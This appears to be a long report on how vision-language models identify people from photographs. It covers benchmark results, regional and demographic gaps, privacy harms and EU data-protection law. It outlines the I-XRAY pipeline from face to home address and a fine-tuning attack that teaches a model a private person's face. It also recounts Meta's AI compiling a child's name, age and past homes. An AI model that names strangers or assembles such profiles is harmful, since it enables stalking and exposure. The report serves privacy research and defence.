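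Llama and Mistral made a different error on the poster, getting the context right but giving out-of-date names. Llama recognised the Fantastic Four and listed three actors from the 2005 film. Its fourth name was that of the novelist Michael Chabon, perhaps a mistake for Michael Chiklis, who was in that cast. Mistral gave five names for four people, mixing actors from the 2005 and 2015 films and adding Krasinski, who played one of the characters in a different film. Both models seem to have relied more on the costumes and title than on the faces. The same error could occur with a football shirt after a transfer, or with a picture of a government after an election. Llama did warn that its names were only likely, but a strict grader would ignore this, as WorldVQA's grading instructions count a wrong guess as wrong even if the model says it is unsure.

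Qwen answered with four character names, which is partly a problem of interpretation because "Who is this?" can mean the actor or the role. A grader has to decide in advance which one counts as correct.

A grader who checks only whether the right names appear will miss errors of order, such as Llama's answer for Chan and Zuckerberg. Anyone who used that answer as a caption would label each person with the other's name. Tests with one face per photograph can't detect this error. To avoid it, a model has to match each name to a position in the picture, and it learns little about how to do this from captions that only list the people.

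Some wrong names have no such visible cause. The pilot test in *VLMs Need Words*, in which InternVL3.5 took Messi for Ronaldo, covered 21 very famous people with four pictures of each. Of the 84 answers, 9 were right, 65 gave a wrong name and 10 were some form of "I don't know", so accuracy was about 12% when the model gave a name. For members of the band BTS, it gave the name "Park Yohan" in 10 of 28 answers, and it once identified J-Hope as his bandmate Jungkook. It also identified the actor Steven Yeun as Shuichi Saihara, a character in a video game. The pictures were apparently AI-generated likenesses with new clothes and hairstyles, so ordinary photographs might produce fewer errors. Still, the answers show that a model can produce a name of the right kind when it fails to retrieve the correct one.

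Giving a celebrity's name to someone who isn't famous is potentially the most troubling error, but the celebrity tests described here hardly measure it because they consist of famous people. Rubab and colleagues' work on CLIP suggests that the problem is real, since rejecting almost everyone outside the list of names also eliminated many of CLIP's correct answers. In the test of six models, none gave the programmer a celebrity's name, but that was only one photograph. A tester would need photographs of about 300 different people who aren't famous, with no false names, to show with reasonable confidence that a model mislabels fewer than 1% of such people.

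## Do the prompt's language and the celebrity's home region matter?

When asked in English, Qwen 2.5 VL named 93% of the internationally known people in Peinl and Tischler's photographs but only 17% of the people known mainly in Germany. Asking in German raised the second figure to 18%. The language of the question and the person in the picture affect a score separately, so a test has to vary each on its own to measure its effect.

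Suppose a model names celebrities from two regions, A and B, first with prompts in English and then with prompts in region B's language (the figures are invented):

| | Celebrities from region A | Celebrities from region B | Regional gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Prompt in region B's language | 88% | 66% | 22 points |

The table's rows are prompt languages, and its columns are the celebrities' home regions. Prompting in region B's language adds 6 points for region B's celebrities and subtracts 2 for region A's, which narrows the gap between them from 30 points to 22. The remaining gap must have some other cause.

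A tester who asked about region A's celebrities only in English, and about region B's only in their own language, would get scores of 90% and 66% but couldn't tell how much of the difference came from language and how much from region. With only 100 pictures for each combination of region and language, and a different set each time, chance alone could move the 8-point figure by about 16 points either way. Using the same pictures in both languages reduces that noise, because a blurred photograph then lowers both scores.

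### German and international celebrities

Peinl and Tischler tested all four combinations of prompt language and celebrity group. They added 153 pictures of people known in Germany, such as the singer Helene Fischer, the politician Markus Söder and the footballer Toni Kroos, to their 99 pictures of international celebrities. Every model answered once in German and once in English. Three language models, from French, American and Chinese developers, graded the answers and ignored formatting.

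| Model | German celebrities, German prompt | German celebrities, English prompt | International, German prompt | International, English prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 VL 7B | 18.3% | 17.2% | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 11.1% | 9.4% | 83.3% | 84.8% |
| Pixtral | 7.4% | 6.5% | 81.8% | 80.8% |
| Aria | 9.2% | 7.8% | 78.3% | 78.8% |
| Ovis 1.6 9B | 11.1% | 10.2% | 64.6% | 59.6% |
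| Phi 3.5 Vision | 4.6% | 2.0% | 62.1% | 69.2% |
| InternVL 2.5 38B | 5.2% | 3.9% | 49.5% | 48.5% |
| PaliGemma 2 | 5.4% | 1.7% | 38.4% | 27.3% |
| MiniCPM 2.6 | 3.3% | 0.0% | 26.3% | 24.2% |

Qwen's gap between the two groups was 75.7 points in English and 73.1 in German. Across all 14 models in the study, the gap averaged about 56 points in English and 55 in German, so the language of the question accounts for almost none of it.

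German prompts seemed to help a little with German celebrities. Thirteen of the 14 models named more of them in German, but the average gain was 1.4 percentage points, or about two pictures in 153. With international celebrities, seven models did better in English and seven in German. The language made a big difference for a few models. PaliGemma 2 did 11 points better on international celebrities in German, and Phi 3.5 Vision did 7 points better in English.

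The models that recognised the most international celebrities also had the widest gaps between international and German celebrities. For sights, the models that did best on international ones had narrower gaps. The gap between German and international sights averaged 31 points among models that scored 95% or more on the international ones, and 54 points among those that scored below 83%. Perhaps this is because tourists photograph sights such as the Brandenburg Gate and caption them in many languages, while a German television host appears mostly in German media.

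The two sets of celebrities differ in how widely they are known as well as in nationality. The international set includes the French president Emmanuel Macron and the Brazilian footballer Neymar as well as Americans, and everyone in it is famous in many countries, while most people in the German set are famous only in Germany. The models might also have scored badly on a set of Americans known only in the United States. Peinl and Tischler acknowledge that even Germans might not recognise everyone in the German set, and they had no German volunteers to compare with the models.

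The source of the pictures is a less likely explanation. The table's figures for both groups come from pictures that the team gathered from public websites, not from the public collection of celebrity pictures, on which PaliGemma 2 did much better in both languages. Qwen's score differed by only about 5 points between the team's international pictures and the public collection, compared with more than 70 points between German and international celebrities.

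### Western and Asian celebrities

Feng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Large and Small MLLMs*, showed four models 15 pictures of celebrities from around the world. LLaVA-NeXT, a small open model, named five of the nine Western celebrities and none of the Asian ones. It recognised Steve Jobs but not the Korean singer IU. GPT-4V and GPT-4o named nobody, and GPT-4o responded that it couldn't answer. Phi-3-Vision scored one and a half, with the half point for a partly correct answer. Feng and colleagues attributed its difficulty to a policy of blocking faces.

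Only LLaVA-NeXT's result bears on region, and it is weak evidence. Five successes in nine pictures of Westerners are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 21% to 86%. If the other six celebrities were all Asian, the model's failure on all six is compatible with a true rate as high as 46%. If a model were equally good with both groups and identified five of the 15 celebrities, all five would be Westerners about 4% of the time. That is fairly unusual, but the team didn't match the celebrities for fame, and Jobs and IU differ in much more than home region.

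LLaVA-NeXT also failed to recognise any of the Chinese landscapes or buildings in the same study's landmark test, which suggests that its weakness extended beyond faces.

A model built in Asia doesn't necessarily do better with Asian celebrities. In the pilot test in *VLMs Need Words*, the Chinese model InternVL3.5 recognised Obama and Trump but hardly anyone else. It failed on all four pictures of Jack Ma, the Chinese founder of Alibaba, answering three times that it didn't know and once with the name Chen Songlian.

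### Does the language of the question matter in other tasks?

A much larger test of prompt language used text without any pictures. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) asked 36 models what they knew about thousands of people, tools and other subjects. Each question gave the name and a short description, such as a person's job and employer. A model earned credit only if it stated a correct, specific fact that the question didn't give away. A subject's NameRank score, which measures how widely language models recognise the name, is the share of the 36 models that earned credit.

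Li and Shi repeated the questions in Chinese for 240 of the subjects. No group's average moved by more than 0.04. A group of Chinese-named research fellows gained 0.018, and five Western politicians lost 0.039. The 16 Chinese models were no more sensitive to the change of language than the 20 Western ones.

Some individual scores changed more. The score for Pan Zhou, one of the research fellows, rose from 0.08 to 0.22, which means about three models recognised him in English and eight in Chinese. The score for the American software founder Harrison Chase fell by 0.19. In general, Chinese prompts helped most with Chinese names that the models rarely recognised.

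Location made a larger difference than language. Computer science academics at American institutions scored 0.64 on average, and those at Chinese institutions scored 0.33. The Chinese group had only eight people, so the size of that gap is uncertain, but it is several times larger than the change in any group's score when the question was asked in a different language.

Naming a face is harder, because the model has to supply the name instead of reading it in the question. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy on questions about cultural concepts was about 8 to 28 points lower when the questions relied on a picture than when they used text, and GPT-5.2 had the largest drop. NameRank makes a large effect of prompt language seem less likely for faces, but it doesn't rule one out.

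*Traveling Across Languages* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) did use pictures, but of landmarks. It asked 3,000 multiple-choice questions about the history and culture of 1,500 landmarks, each in 15 languages. The last column measures consistency, which is based on how many questions a model answers correctly in both of the languages being compared.

| Model | English | Landmark's local language | Other languages | Consistency |
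|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.3% | 69.2% | 64.4% | 85.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 64.5% | 65.1% | 59.0% | 86.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.6% | 55.2% | 51.0% | 80.9 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 51.2% | 44.7% | 41.2% | 64.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 43.8% | 38.7% | 35.1% | 58.3 |

The two strongest models did about as well in the local language as in English, but every model did worse in any other language. This would affect a French tourist asking about Tokyo Tower in French, or someone asking about a Korean singer in Portuguese. Testing only in English and the celebrity's own language would miss this problem.

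The model seems to lose some accuracy after it has recognised the landmark. Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o to identify the landmark first, translate the question into English and then reason towards an answer. Its accuracy in the other languages rose from 64.4% to 69.0%, slightly above its original English score, although the same instructions also improved its English score. A question that asks only for a name requires less work after recognition, so the effect may be smaller for celebrities. The team used Gemini to translate the questions and couldn't check every translation, so translation errors may account for part of the drop.

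*CVQA* (2024), a multiple-choice benchmark with 10,374 questions from 30 countries, comes closer to a multilingual celebrity test. In one of its ten categories, "Public Figure and Pop-Culture", LLaVA-1.5 scored 44.5% in English and 36.3% in the local language, where guessing would give 25%. The published comparison for stronger models combines all ten categories. GPT-4o scored 75.4% in English and 74.3% in local languages, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did slightly better in local languages than in English. These models are all old, but the pattern matches the landmark test, with a large drop for weak models and almost none for strong ones.

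*CVQA* is less useful for comparing regions. Volunteers from each country wrote their own questions, and some groups wrote harder ones than others, so the paper cautions against comparing countries directly. It also found that telling the models which country each picture came from made little difference.

### Explaining the regional gap

The most obvious explanation is that the training data contain fewer captioned pictures of people from some regions. Tests on other subjects fit this. *CultureVLM* (2025), a study of cultural knowledge covering more than 100 countries, found that models did best on the Americas and much worse on Asia and Africa. It suggests a shortage of digitised material in English as a likely cause.

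Pictures may not be the only training data that matter. Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *See It from My Perspective*, tested how models label everyday objects, answer questions about images and judge the emotion in works of art. They measured Western bias as a ratio:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{\text{accuracy on Western examples}}{\text{accuracy on East Asian examples}}$$

A bias of 1 means equal accuracy for both regions. If region A in the invented example is the West and region B is East Asia, the bias is 1.5 with English prompts and 1.33 with prompts in region B's language. Nearly all the existing models tested had a Western bias, and prompting in Chinese didn't consistently reduce it.

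Ananthram and colleagues then looked for a cause by building their own models, which had the same image encoder but different language models. Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens of English text, and Baichuan 2 on the same amount of English and Chinese text combined. The models built on Baichuan 2 were less biased, even when the questions were in English. Chinese prompts also reduced the bias much more when the language model had been trained on a lot of Chinese. None of the tasks involved naming faces, but a language model trained on a lot of text about a Korean actor may also learn more easily which face goes with the name.

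The effect of fame is harder to separate from that of region, because a person can be famous among speakers of one language and almost unknown among speakers of another. In a test of 258 news events, Li and Shi adjusted for one measure of fame, how often people had viewed each event's article on English Wikipedia. After that adjustment, most regions scored within about 0.025 of the English-speaking countries. Only South and Southeast Asia remained clearly lower, by 0.068.

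This suggests that attention in English explains much of the regional difference, at least for events and in text. The models may still treat the regions unequally, because this comparison counts an event as minor if it dominated the news in Hindi but drew few readers in English. A similar test for celebrities would need to measure fame in both English and the person's home language.

Shared names may add to the problem. Li and Shi cite earlier work by Li in which common East Asian surnames roughly halved a researcher's chance of recognition. When many people have the same name, facts are harder for a model to match to the right person. Faces could be harder to match too, since captions would put the same name beside pictures of several people.

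### When grading or refusals look like a language effect

Names can differ between languages, which affects both the model and the grader. The effect can be large, as in Peinl and Tischler's test with animal pictures. For animals found in Germany, Qwen gave the correct English name 57% of the time and the correct German name 26% of the time. It gave the correct scientific name about 71% of the time whether prompted in English or German, so it often recognised an animal but couldn't give its German name.

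Llama had the same trouble without a picture. Given the scientific name of the chaffinch, it couldn't supply the German name, *Buchfink*, although it could give the scientific name when given the German one. Toni Kroos has the same name in both languages, which probably helps explain why the prompt's language mattered so little for celebrities.

Results from German may therefore be a poor guide to results in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic or Hindi, where a name changes script and sometimes changes altogether. Jack Ma, for example, is Ma Yun in Chinese. A grader that accepts only one spelling could mark a correct answer wrong. If a model recognises 60 out of 100 Korean stars in both languages, but the grader rejects a tenth of its correct Korean answers over spelling, its score in Korean will be 54%, 6 points lower solely because of the grading.

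Grading can also give one prompt language a false advantage. Li and Shi first used a score that gave more credit for covering more facts. Chinese prompts seemed to improve recognition of Chinese names considerably, because the models wrote longer answers in Chinese. The advantage largely disappeared when they checked only whether the answer contained one specific, correct fact.

Refusals could have a similar effect if a model declines more often in one language than another. *MultiPriv* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 models on privacy-related tasks in English and Chinese. Many of the tasks were about 40 invented people. The paper concluded that safety training works inconsistently across languages. On recognising direct identifiers such as faces and names, GPT-5 scored 0.428 in English and 0.606 in Chinese, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.425 and 0.419.

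The benchmark counts a refusal as a failure, so GPT-5's higher score in Chinese could mean that it refused less often, did the task better, or both. Fewer refusals in Chinese could also look like better recognition in a celebrity test. Peinl and Tischler's celebrity scores don't separate refusals from wrong names either, but they found a gap of almost the same size in both languages, so refusals in one language can't explain much of it.

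### Skin tone, ethnicity and gender

The celebrity tests described so far don't compare accuracy by skin tone or gender, so the closest evidence comes from face verification tests. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026) tested four models with 120 samples from each of eight groups. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 80.1% of the time for Asian women and 94.5% for both Black women and white men. Qwen 2.5 Omni was also least accurate for Asian women, at 58.0%. Gemma 3n and Phi-4 Multimodal were least accurate for Indian women, at 64.2% and 55.0%.

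The group with the most errors can change with the test. Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026), in *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, compared nine open models on two collections of faces, IJB-C and Racial Faces in-the-Wild. They reported the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where a model wrongly accepts different people as often as it wrongly rejects the same person. Lower is better, and 50% is no better than guessing. These are the results for Qwen2-VL-7B:

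| Collection | African | Caucasian | East Asian | South Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJB-C | 6.3% | 9.1% | 7.5% | 6.0% |
| Racial Faces in-the-Wild | 39.6% | 34.6% | 24.4% | 34.1% |

On IJB-C, white people had the highest error rate in five of the eight models that gave usable scores. On the other collection, African people had the highest rate in all eight. Gender made less difference than ethnicity, and error rates for men and women differed by at most 3.8 points on IJB-C. Overall error rates were much lower on IJB-C, probably because it has more pictures of each person, which let the researchers average over many comparisons.

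Öztürk and colleagues also found that an inaccurate model can appear fair. Ovis1.5 had some of the most even results on Racial Faces in-the-Wild, but its accuracy was close to chance for every group. Similarly, in the German study, MiniCPM had the smallest gap between German and international celebrities mainly because it recognised few people from either group.

None of this shows how often a model names people correctly. The available evidence on gender and naming comes from text. Li and Shi found that computer science academics with typically male names scored 0.085 higher than those with typically female names. The difference was 0.21 for actors and 0.27 for athletes, but they attribute these larger gaps to the men in their sample being more famous. A test using photographs would have the same problem, so it would need to compare men and women of similar fame.

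## What harm can come from naming faces?

A photograph of a stranger, such as a woman of about thirty in a green coat on a train, usually gives a viewer little to act on. With her name, the viewer can look her up on employers' websites, in court records, on social media and on the American sites that sell home addresses. The viewer can then learn where she works, where she lives and who her relatives are, and use that information to stalk her, harass her or expose something she had kept private.

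Most of what is known about the whole chain comes from face search services, which are face recognition systems that compare a face with images from a large part of the web.

### From a face to a front door

Clearview AI, an American company, collected pictures from social media and other websites and sells searches of them to the police. Kashmir Hill reported in *The New York Times* in January 2020 that the company had gathered more than three billion images. Two months later she reported that its investors and friends had used its app. A New York supermarket billionaire saw his daughter in a restaurant with a man he didn't know, and asked a waiter to take the man's picture. The app identified the man as a venture capitalist from San Francisco.

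PimEyes sells a similar search to the public. It shows web pages containing faces that match an uploaded picture, and the user can often find the person's name on the page. In 2022 Hill tried it on a dozen colleagues, with their consent, and it found pictures of all of them, including some they had never seen. CNN reported the same year on an engineer who searched for her own face and found explicit pictures from a time in her youth when she had been coerced.

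In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, joined such tools together in a demonstration called I-XRAY:

1. A pair of Meta's camera glasses streamed video of whoever was in front of the wearer.
2. A program picked out a face and submitted it to PimEyes.
3. A language model read the matching web pages and extracted a name and other details.
4. The program looked up the name on a people-search site, which could supply a home address, a phone number and the names of relatives.

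The students tried it on strangers on public transport and greeted them as if they had met before. They didn't release the code. PimEyes did all the face matching, and the language model only read text.

Before these tools, a private detective could try to identify a stranger by showing a photograph around a neighbourhood, but the work took days, cost money and risked alerting the person. That effort protected people from anyone with only a passing interest. When the search takes seconds, a man on a train can look up a woman on impulse while she is still in his carriage, then mention her employer by name and pass for an acquaintance. She can't see the search happen, and she can't change her face afterwards to prevent another one.

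This kind of harassment goes back to at least 2016, when Global Voices reported that users of a Russian forum were running pictures of pornographic actresses and sex workers through FindFace, a service that searched profiles on the social network VKontakte. The users then sent the pictures to the women's families and friends.

### Teaching a model a private person's face

An ordinary vision-language model can name many celebrities from photographs, but it has seldom been trained on enough captioned pictures of a private person to name them too. Someone can add that ability by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on a small collection of examples. *DP²-VL* (Miao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who gathers a person's photographs from social media, captions them with her name, and fine-tunes a model on them. The attacker then puts the model online, where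 anyone who uploads a new picture of her may receive her name.

Miao and colleagues built seven collections of photographs, one for identity alone and six for connections such as couples, colleagues, classmates and the owners of pets or cars. Each covered ten people, with about 25 pictures per person. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5, an open model, on some of the pictures together with synthetic variations, and tested it on the rest. The model identified the person in 95% of cases when asked directly and in 94% when given a general prompt such as "Describe this image in detail", so even a user with no interest in the person's identity could receive the name. The researchers report that fine-tuned models also learned who owned what and who was related to whom.

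This attack doesn't help a stranger on a train identify someone, because the attacker must already know the person's name. But one person who knows the name can use the attack to let everyone else recognise that person. The test was also fairly easy, because it included few people and the new pictures came from the same collections as the training pictures.

Miao and colleagues propose a defence that people could apply to photographs before posting them. It changes each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255, which is hard to see. The program adjusts the pixels over 1,000 rounds to move the embedding that the model computes from the picture away from its original value, *z*, and towards −*z*. A model fine-tuned on these pictures attaches the name to the wrong region of its embedding space, and then fails to connect the name with an ordinary picture of the same person.

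The defence works well only if it covers everything the attacker finds. These are the attacker's success rates in identifying people:

| Share of training pictures protected | General prompt | Direct question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 95.2% |
| 20% | 84.6% | 89.1% |
| 40% | 83.6% | 85.1% |
| 60% | 58.6% | 76.0% |
| 80% | 50.7% | 66.5% |
| All | 2.1% | 7.2% |

Few people could protect every picture of themselves, since friends, employers and local newspapers post pictures too, and older ones are already online. An attacker can also weaken the protection by processing the pictures first. Saving them as heavily compressed JPEG files raised the success rate with general prompts from 2% to 24%, and passing them through an image generator that removes small disturbances raised it to 28%. The protection also worked on two other models, but the team generated it separately for each one. Someone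 posting a picture can't know which model an attacker will choose.

### Linking scattered details to one person

A name is most useful to a stalker if something can link it to other personal details. In the MultiPriv benchmark, Sun and colleagues gave each of their 40 invented people ten images and a written description. Across these they spread identifiers such as faces, fingerprints and names, along with addresses and travel details. The tasks included deciding whether two images concerned the same person, linking a face to a place and then to an identity, and matching a known fact to the right person.

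| Model | Overall accuracy | Accuracy when answered | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 87% | 88% | 1% |
| Llama 4 | 84% | 85% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% | 87% | 4% |
| QvQ-72B | 63% | 70% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 92% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 46% | 91% | 45% |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o had the lowest overall accuracy because of their refusals. They were the most accurate when they answered, so they can identify celebrities at least as well as the other models. In the paper's breakdown by language, GPT-5 refused closer to 50% of the time, which fits its two accuracy figures better than 45% does.

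GPT-5 also refused more tasks when set to reason at length (68%) than when set to reason briefly (about 30%). With longer reasoning, its overall accuracy fell from 50% to 10%, more than the extra refusals can explain, so long reasoning seems to have hurt its answers in some other way too. Prompting GPT-5 to pick out the relevant attributes, link the evidence and then answer raised its accuracy on the tasks it answered from 87% to 95%.

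A commercial developer's refusals protect people only from users of that developer's model. The smallest Qwen3-VL model in the comparison, with 4 billion parameters, scored 87.1% when set to reason, close to the 87.4% scored by the version eight times its size. A model that small can run on a good laptop, where nobody checks what the user asks.

MultiPriv measures how well a model sorts material that somebody has already collected. The models didn't search or name a real person, and real traces are messier than ten tidy images. The work on text profiles described earlier covers collection, because its agents found people by searching the web. Together these studies document well how AI models can get from a name to a profile. None of them could ethically measure whether a profile leads to stalking or harassment, and the evidence for that comes from services such as FindFace.

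### The child in the back seat

An incident in September 2026 shows how detailed a profile an ordinary product can build. Dupré (2026) reported in *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information* that a mother in Utah posted a video of herself and one of her two young daughters singing in a car. The girl's face was visible, but the mother hadn't given the girl's name and said she had never published her children's names on the account.

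When the video appeared on Facebook, Meta's built-in AI suggested the question "Who's the child passenger?" beneath it. The mother clicked on it, and the reply named both daughters. Another suggested question produced their ages, which the AI had worked out from birthday posts and birth announcements, including one by the children's grandmother.

According to Tech Times UK's *'Are You F***ing Kidding Me?'* (2026), another suggested question was where the mother lived, and the AI combined old posts about former homes with newer information. She also said it displayed a photograph she had deleted years earlier, though she acknowledged she couldn't explain how.

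The reported details suggest that the software searched through posts, and face recognition isn't needed to explain them. The software had the mother's account to start from, and her relatives had shared a good deal about the children over the years. It also named the daughter who wasn't in the car, and matching the face in the video wouldn't have been enough to do that. Software may still have compared faces. Meta told Yahoo Tech that the answers used information the user could already access, but that doesn't show how the software selected it. The incident is therefore weak evidence about naming faces and much better evidence about building profiles. It is also separate from NameTag, Meta's face recognition feature for smart glasses.

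Meta's explanation doesn't make clear how much a stranger would have learned. A mother can often see relatives' posts that the public can't, so the same question from someone else's account might have revealed less. Meta conceded that she shouldn't have received the prompts. Marketplace's *How a Meta AI prompt changed one mom's approach to online privacy* (2026) reported in October that the company admitted it had "missed the mark" and had fixed the problem.

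Even if she could already see every post, the AI made it much easier to connect details across them. A birthday greeting from one year and a remark about moving house from another reveal little separately, and hardly anyone would read through a decade of a family's posts to combine them. The AI did so after one click, in answer to a question it had suggested.

### What does a celebrity lose?

Being named harms private people most, because they were protected by being hard to look up. A film star never had that protection, since her name is on posters and anyone who knows it can read her biography. If a chatbot names her in a publicity photograph, the user learns what they could have read in a magazine caption.

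Some of the worst harms to celebrities also don't depend on identifying them from a photograph. The BBC reported that in 2019 a man in Tokyo stalked and assaulted a young pop singer after using a reflection in her eyes in a selfie to find the station she used. He already knew who she was and needed only a location. On this view, a chatbot that refuses to name the singer but readily works out where a photograph was taken is refusing the less dangerous request.

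The counterargument is that how much a name reveals depends on the picture. Naming a celebrity on a red carpet adds nothing new, but naming her in a clinic's waiting room, at a support group or at a child's birthday party reveals that she was there, when, and with whom. A bystander who didn't recognise her would probably have deleted the picture, but once a chatbot has named her, the bystander may be able to sell it to a gossip site. Exposure can therefore harm a celebrity more than it would harm someone unknown.

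Automation could also let someone track a celebrity's movements. A person can recognise a star who walks past, but can't look through every public photograph of a city. A program could send thousands of pictures to a model and keep a dated record of where one actor appeared. This risk is inferred from the models' abilities, so it is less well supported than the documented cases involving face search.

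The claim that celebrities lose little by being named is convincing for very famous people and for pictures from public events, but it gets weaker as the fame becomes more limited or the setting more private. A model that relies only on the face would treat a photo taken at a clinic the same as one taken on a red carpet. A regional newsreader, a former child actor or somebody who went viral once may be recognisable to a model but lack a star's lawyers or bodyguards, and people disagree about which of them count as public figures.

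### Does hiding the face help?

People who post or release photographs often alter the faces to prevent recognition. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Private is Private?*, compared 12 methods designed to do this while keeping the picture useful. Some add faint noise or digital make-up, and others generate a new face. The main test used 99,928 images of 2,069 people. An altered face counted as hidden if face recognition systems no longer matched it to the original, at a threshold where they wrongly match one in 1,000 pairs of different people.

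Only three methods hid most faces, succeeding 93% to 96% of the time. Seven hid 27% or fewer, and three of those hid under 1%. The remaining two hid none. One of those two, Adv-Makeup, leaves a face looking almost unchanged to people. Wei and colleagues think earlier studies made the methods look better because those studies often tested against a single, outdated recognition system.

Even 95% protection per picture leaves someone who posts often at risk. If failures are independent, a person who posts 20 altered pictures has about a 64% chance of being identified from at least one of them. Heavier alteration can also lose too much of the original. CIAGAN, one of the three effective methods, replaces the face, and even the positions of the eyes and mouth were mostly wrong in its output.

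The study didn't test vision-language models, and it didn't include plain blurring or black boxes. A vision-language model may be worse at matching an altered face, but it can use everything else in the picture. Bissias, Bagdasarian and Levine (2026), in *Contrastive Privacy*, devised a way to measure what remains. Let *x′* be the obscured photograph under test, *y* another photograph of the same person, and *y′* the obscured version of *y*. An embedding model supplies a distance *D* between any two pictures, and the leak is:

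$$v = \max\bigl(0,\; D(x',y') - D(x',y)\bigr)$$

Two well-obscured pictures should be closer to each other than either is to an original. If an obscured picture *x′* is 0.50 away from the original *y* but 0.60 away from the obscured *y′*, the leak is the difference, 0.10, which means *x′* still contains something related to what *y′* has lost. A collection's score is its largest leak.

The team used image editors and other AI tools to obscure 30 photographs of Leonardo DiCaprio, then scored 94 obscured versions of the collection with three embedding models. The models found no leak in 4, 11 and 2 versions, and no version passed all three tests. One leak apparently came from a map of the ocean, which linked the photographs to a conference associated with both DiCaprio and the politician John Kerry. Another version passed one test even though the words "Leonardo DiCaprio" were legible behind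 the covered faces, so a pass can be badly wrong. The scores also measure association, not the chance that a chatbot will give the name.

Clothing can also identify people who aren't famous. Bissias and colleagues generated 100 pictures of an invented child and hid her head and skin. An ordinary embedding model detected no leak in these pictures. After they fine-tuned it on the unaltered pictures, it detected a leak of 0.148 in the obscured ones. The leak disappeared when they also hid her clothes. A classmate, or a model trained on her family's pictures, could therefore recognise a child's coat in a picture that hides her face, even if a stranger may learn nothing from it.

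### When the name is wrong

The same study tested Gemini 3 Pro on one obscured photograph of DiCaprio and Kerry. When asked whether anything in it could identify DiCaprio, the model answered that the man on the right could be identified as him. When asked whether he could be identified conclusively, it answered no, citing several of the same details, including a red bracelet. When asked who the people were, with no names suggested, it named them as Nigel Farage, the British politician, and Tucker Carlson, the American broadcaster. Repeating the question produced other names.

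One photograph is enough to show that suggesting a name can lead a model to give reasons for it, but not how often this happens. This is a danger when a user already suspects somebody. For example, someone might ask a chatbot whether a blurry picture of a thief could be his neighbour. A reply that mentions a similar jacket and hairline may sound like independent confirmation, although the user supplied the name.

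Police use of face recognition shows how serious a wrong name can be. In January 2020 officers in Detroit arrested Robert Williams at his home for stealing watches, after a face recognition system had matched his driving licence photograph to a frame from a shop's security camera. They held him for about 30 hours for a theft he hadn't committed. The police had given too much weight to a match that was only a lead. The vision-language studies described here don't follow the effects of a wrong answer, but a chatbot's user has less training than a detective and nobody to review the decision.

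The rarer a person is among the pictures searched, the larger the share of matches that are wrong. Suppose someone tracks an actor by running pictures of 10,000 different passers-by through a model, and one of them is the actor. The model recognises him 90% of the time and mistakes one stranger in 1,000 for him. It will report about ten strangers as the actor, so each reported sighting has about an 8% chance of being real, and a fan who goes to one of those locations will very likely find the wrong man.

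Fine-tuning a model on a private person may create a similar risk. Miao and colleagues noticed that when pictures were heavily blurred, their fine-tuned model tended to repeat personal details it had memorised, whatever the picture showed. A model trained to expose one woman might therefore give her name to somebody else. A false name can harm two people, since the person in the picture may face a stranger's anger and the person named may be blamed for what the picture shows. Neither is likely to see the chat and correct the mistake.

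## What does the law say about models that name faces?

Most laws on face recognition are written for systems that have a gallery of labelled faces. A vision-language model doesn't have one, so whether a law covers it depends on the law's definitions. Courts have decided few of the relevant questions.

### When a photograph becomes biometric data

The European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, covers any information about an identifiable person. A recognisable photograph is therefore personal data, whether or not the person in it is famous. A company that processes the photograph needs a legal basis, such as the person's consent or a legitimate interest that the person's interests don't override.

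The law treats biometric data more strictly. Article 4(14) defines them as personal data that result from "specific technical processing" of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and can uniquely identify that person. Recital 51, in the law's explanatory preamble, says a photograph qualifies only when it is processed by technical means that allow unique identification or authentication. On this basis, an official answer in the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas (2018), concluded that printing a simple JPEG portrait on the country's Public Service Card didn't involve biometric data. The British version of the law has the same wording on photographs (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 51 UK GDPR*).

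Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing biometric data for the purpose of uniquely identifying someone, unless one of ten exceptions applies. Thomas Helbing's legal commentary, *Biometric Data (Article 4(14) GDPR)*, treats the purpose as decisive.

Suppose a user uploads a picture of an actress and asks who she is. If the model names her from her face, its processing has allowed unique identification, which was the purpose of the request. Neither article mentions a stored collection of faces, so there is a good case that Article 9 applies. If the user asks only what colour her dress is, the image encoder computes the same embedding, but nobody is trying to identify her. If the model reads her name from a caption, it may not need biometric data, although the name is still personal data.

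A developer could reply that the encoder processes the whole picture rather than measuring a face, and that the model can identify only people whose names it has learned. On that view, the same computation would produce biometric data for the actress but not for her driver. No court appears to have ruled on this argument. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, which may protect the user but not the company that runs the model.

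### Does fame remove the protection?

One exception, Article 9(2)(e), covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". The person has to have done this herself, so a paparazzi picture doesn't count, even if newspapers print it. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice held that the person must have clearly and deliberately chosen to make the data available to the general public.

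The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, reads this exception narrowly. In its *Guidelines 05/2022* on police use of facial recognition, it distinguishes a photograph from the biometric data that software can extract from it. On its reading, posting a selfie on an open account doesn't make that data public. The guidelines concern a separate law on policing, though that law uses the same phrase.

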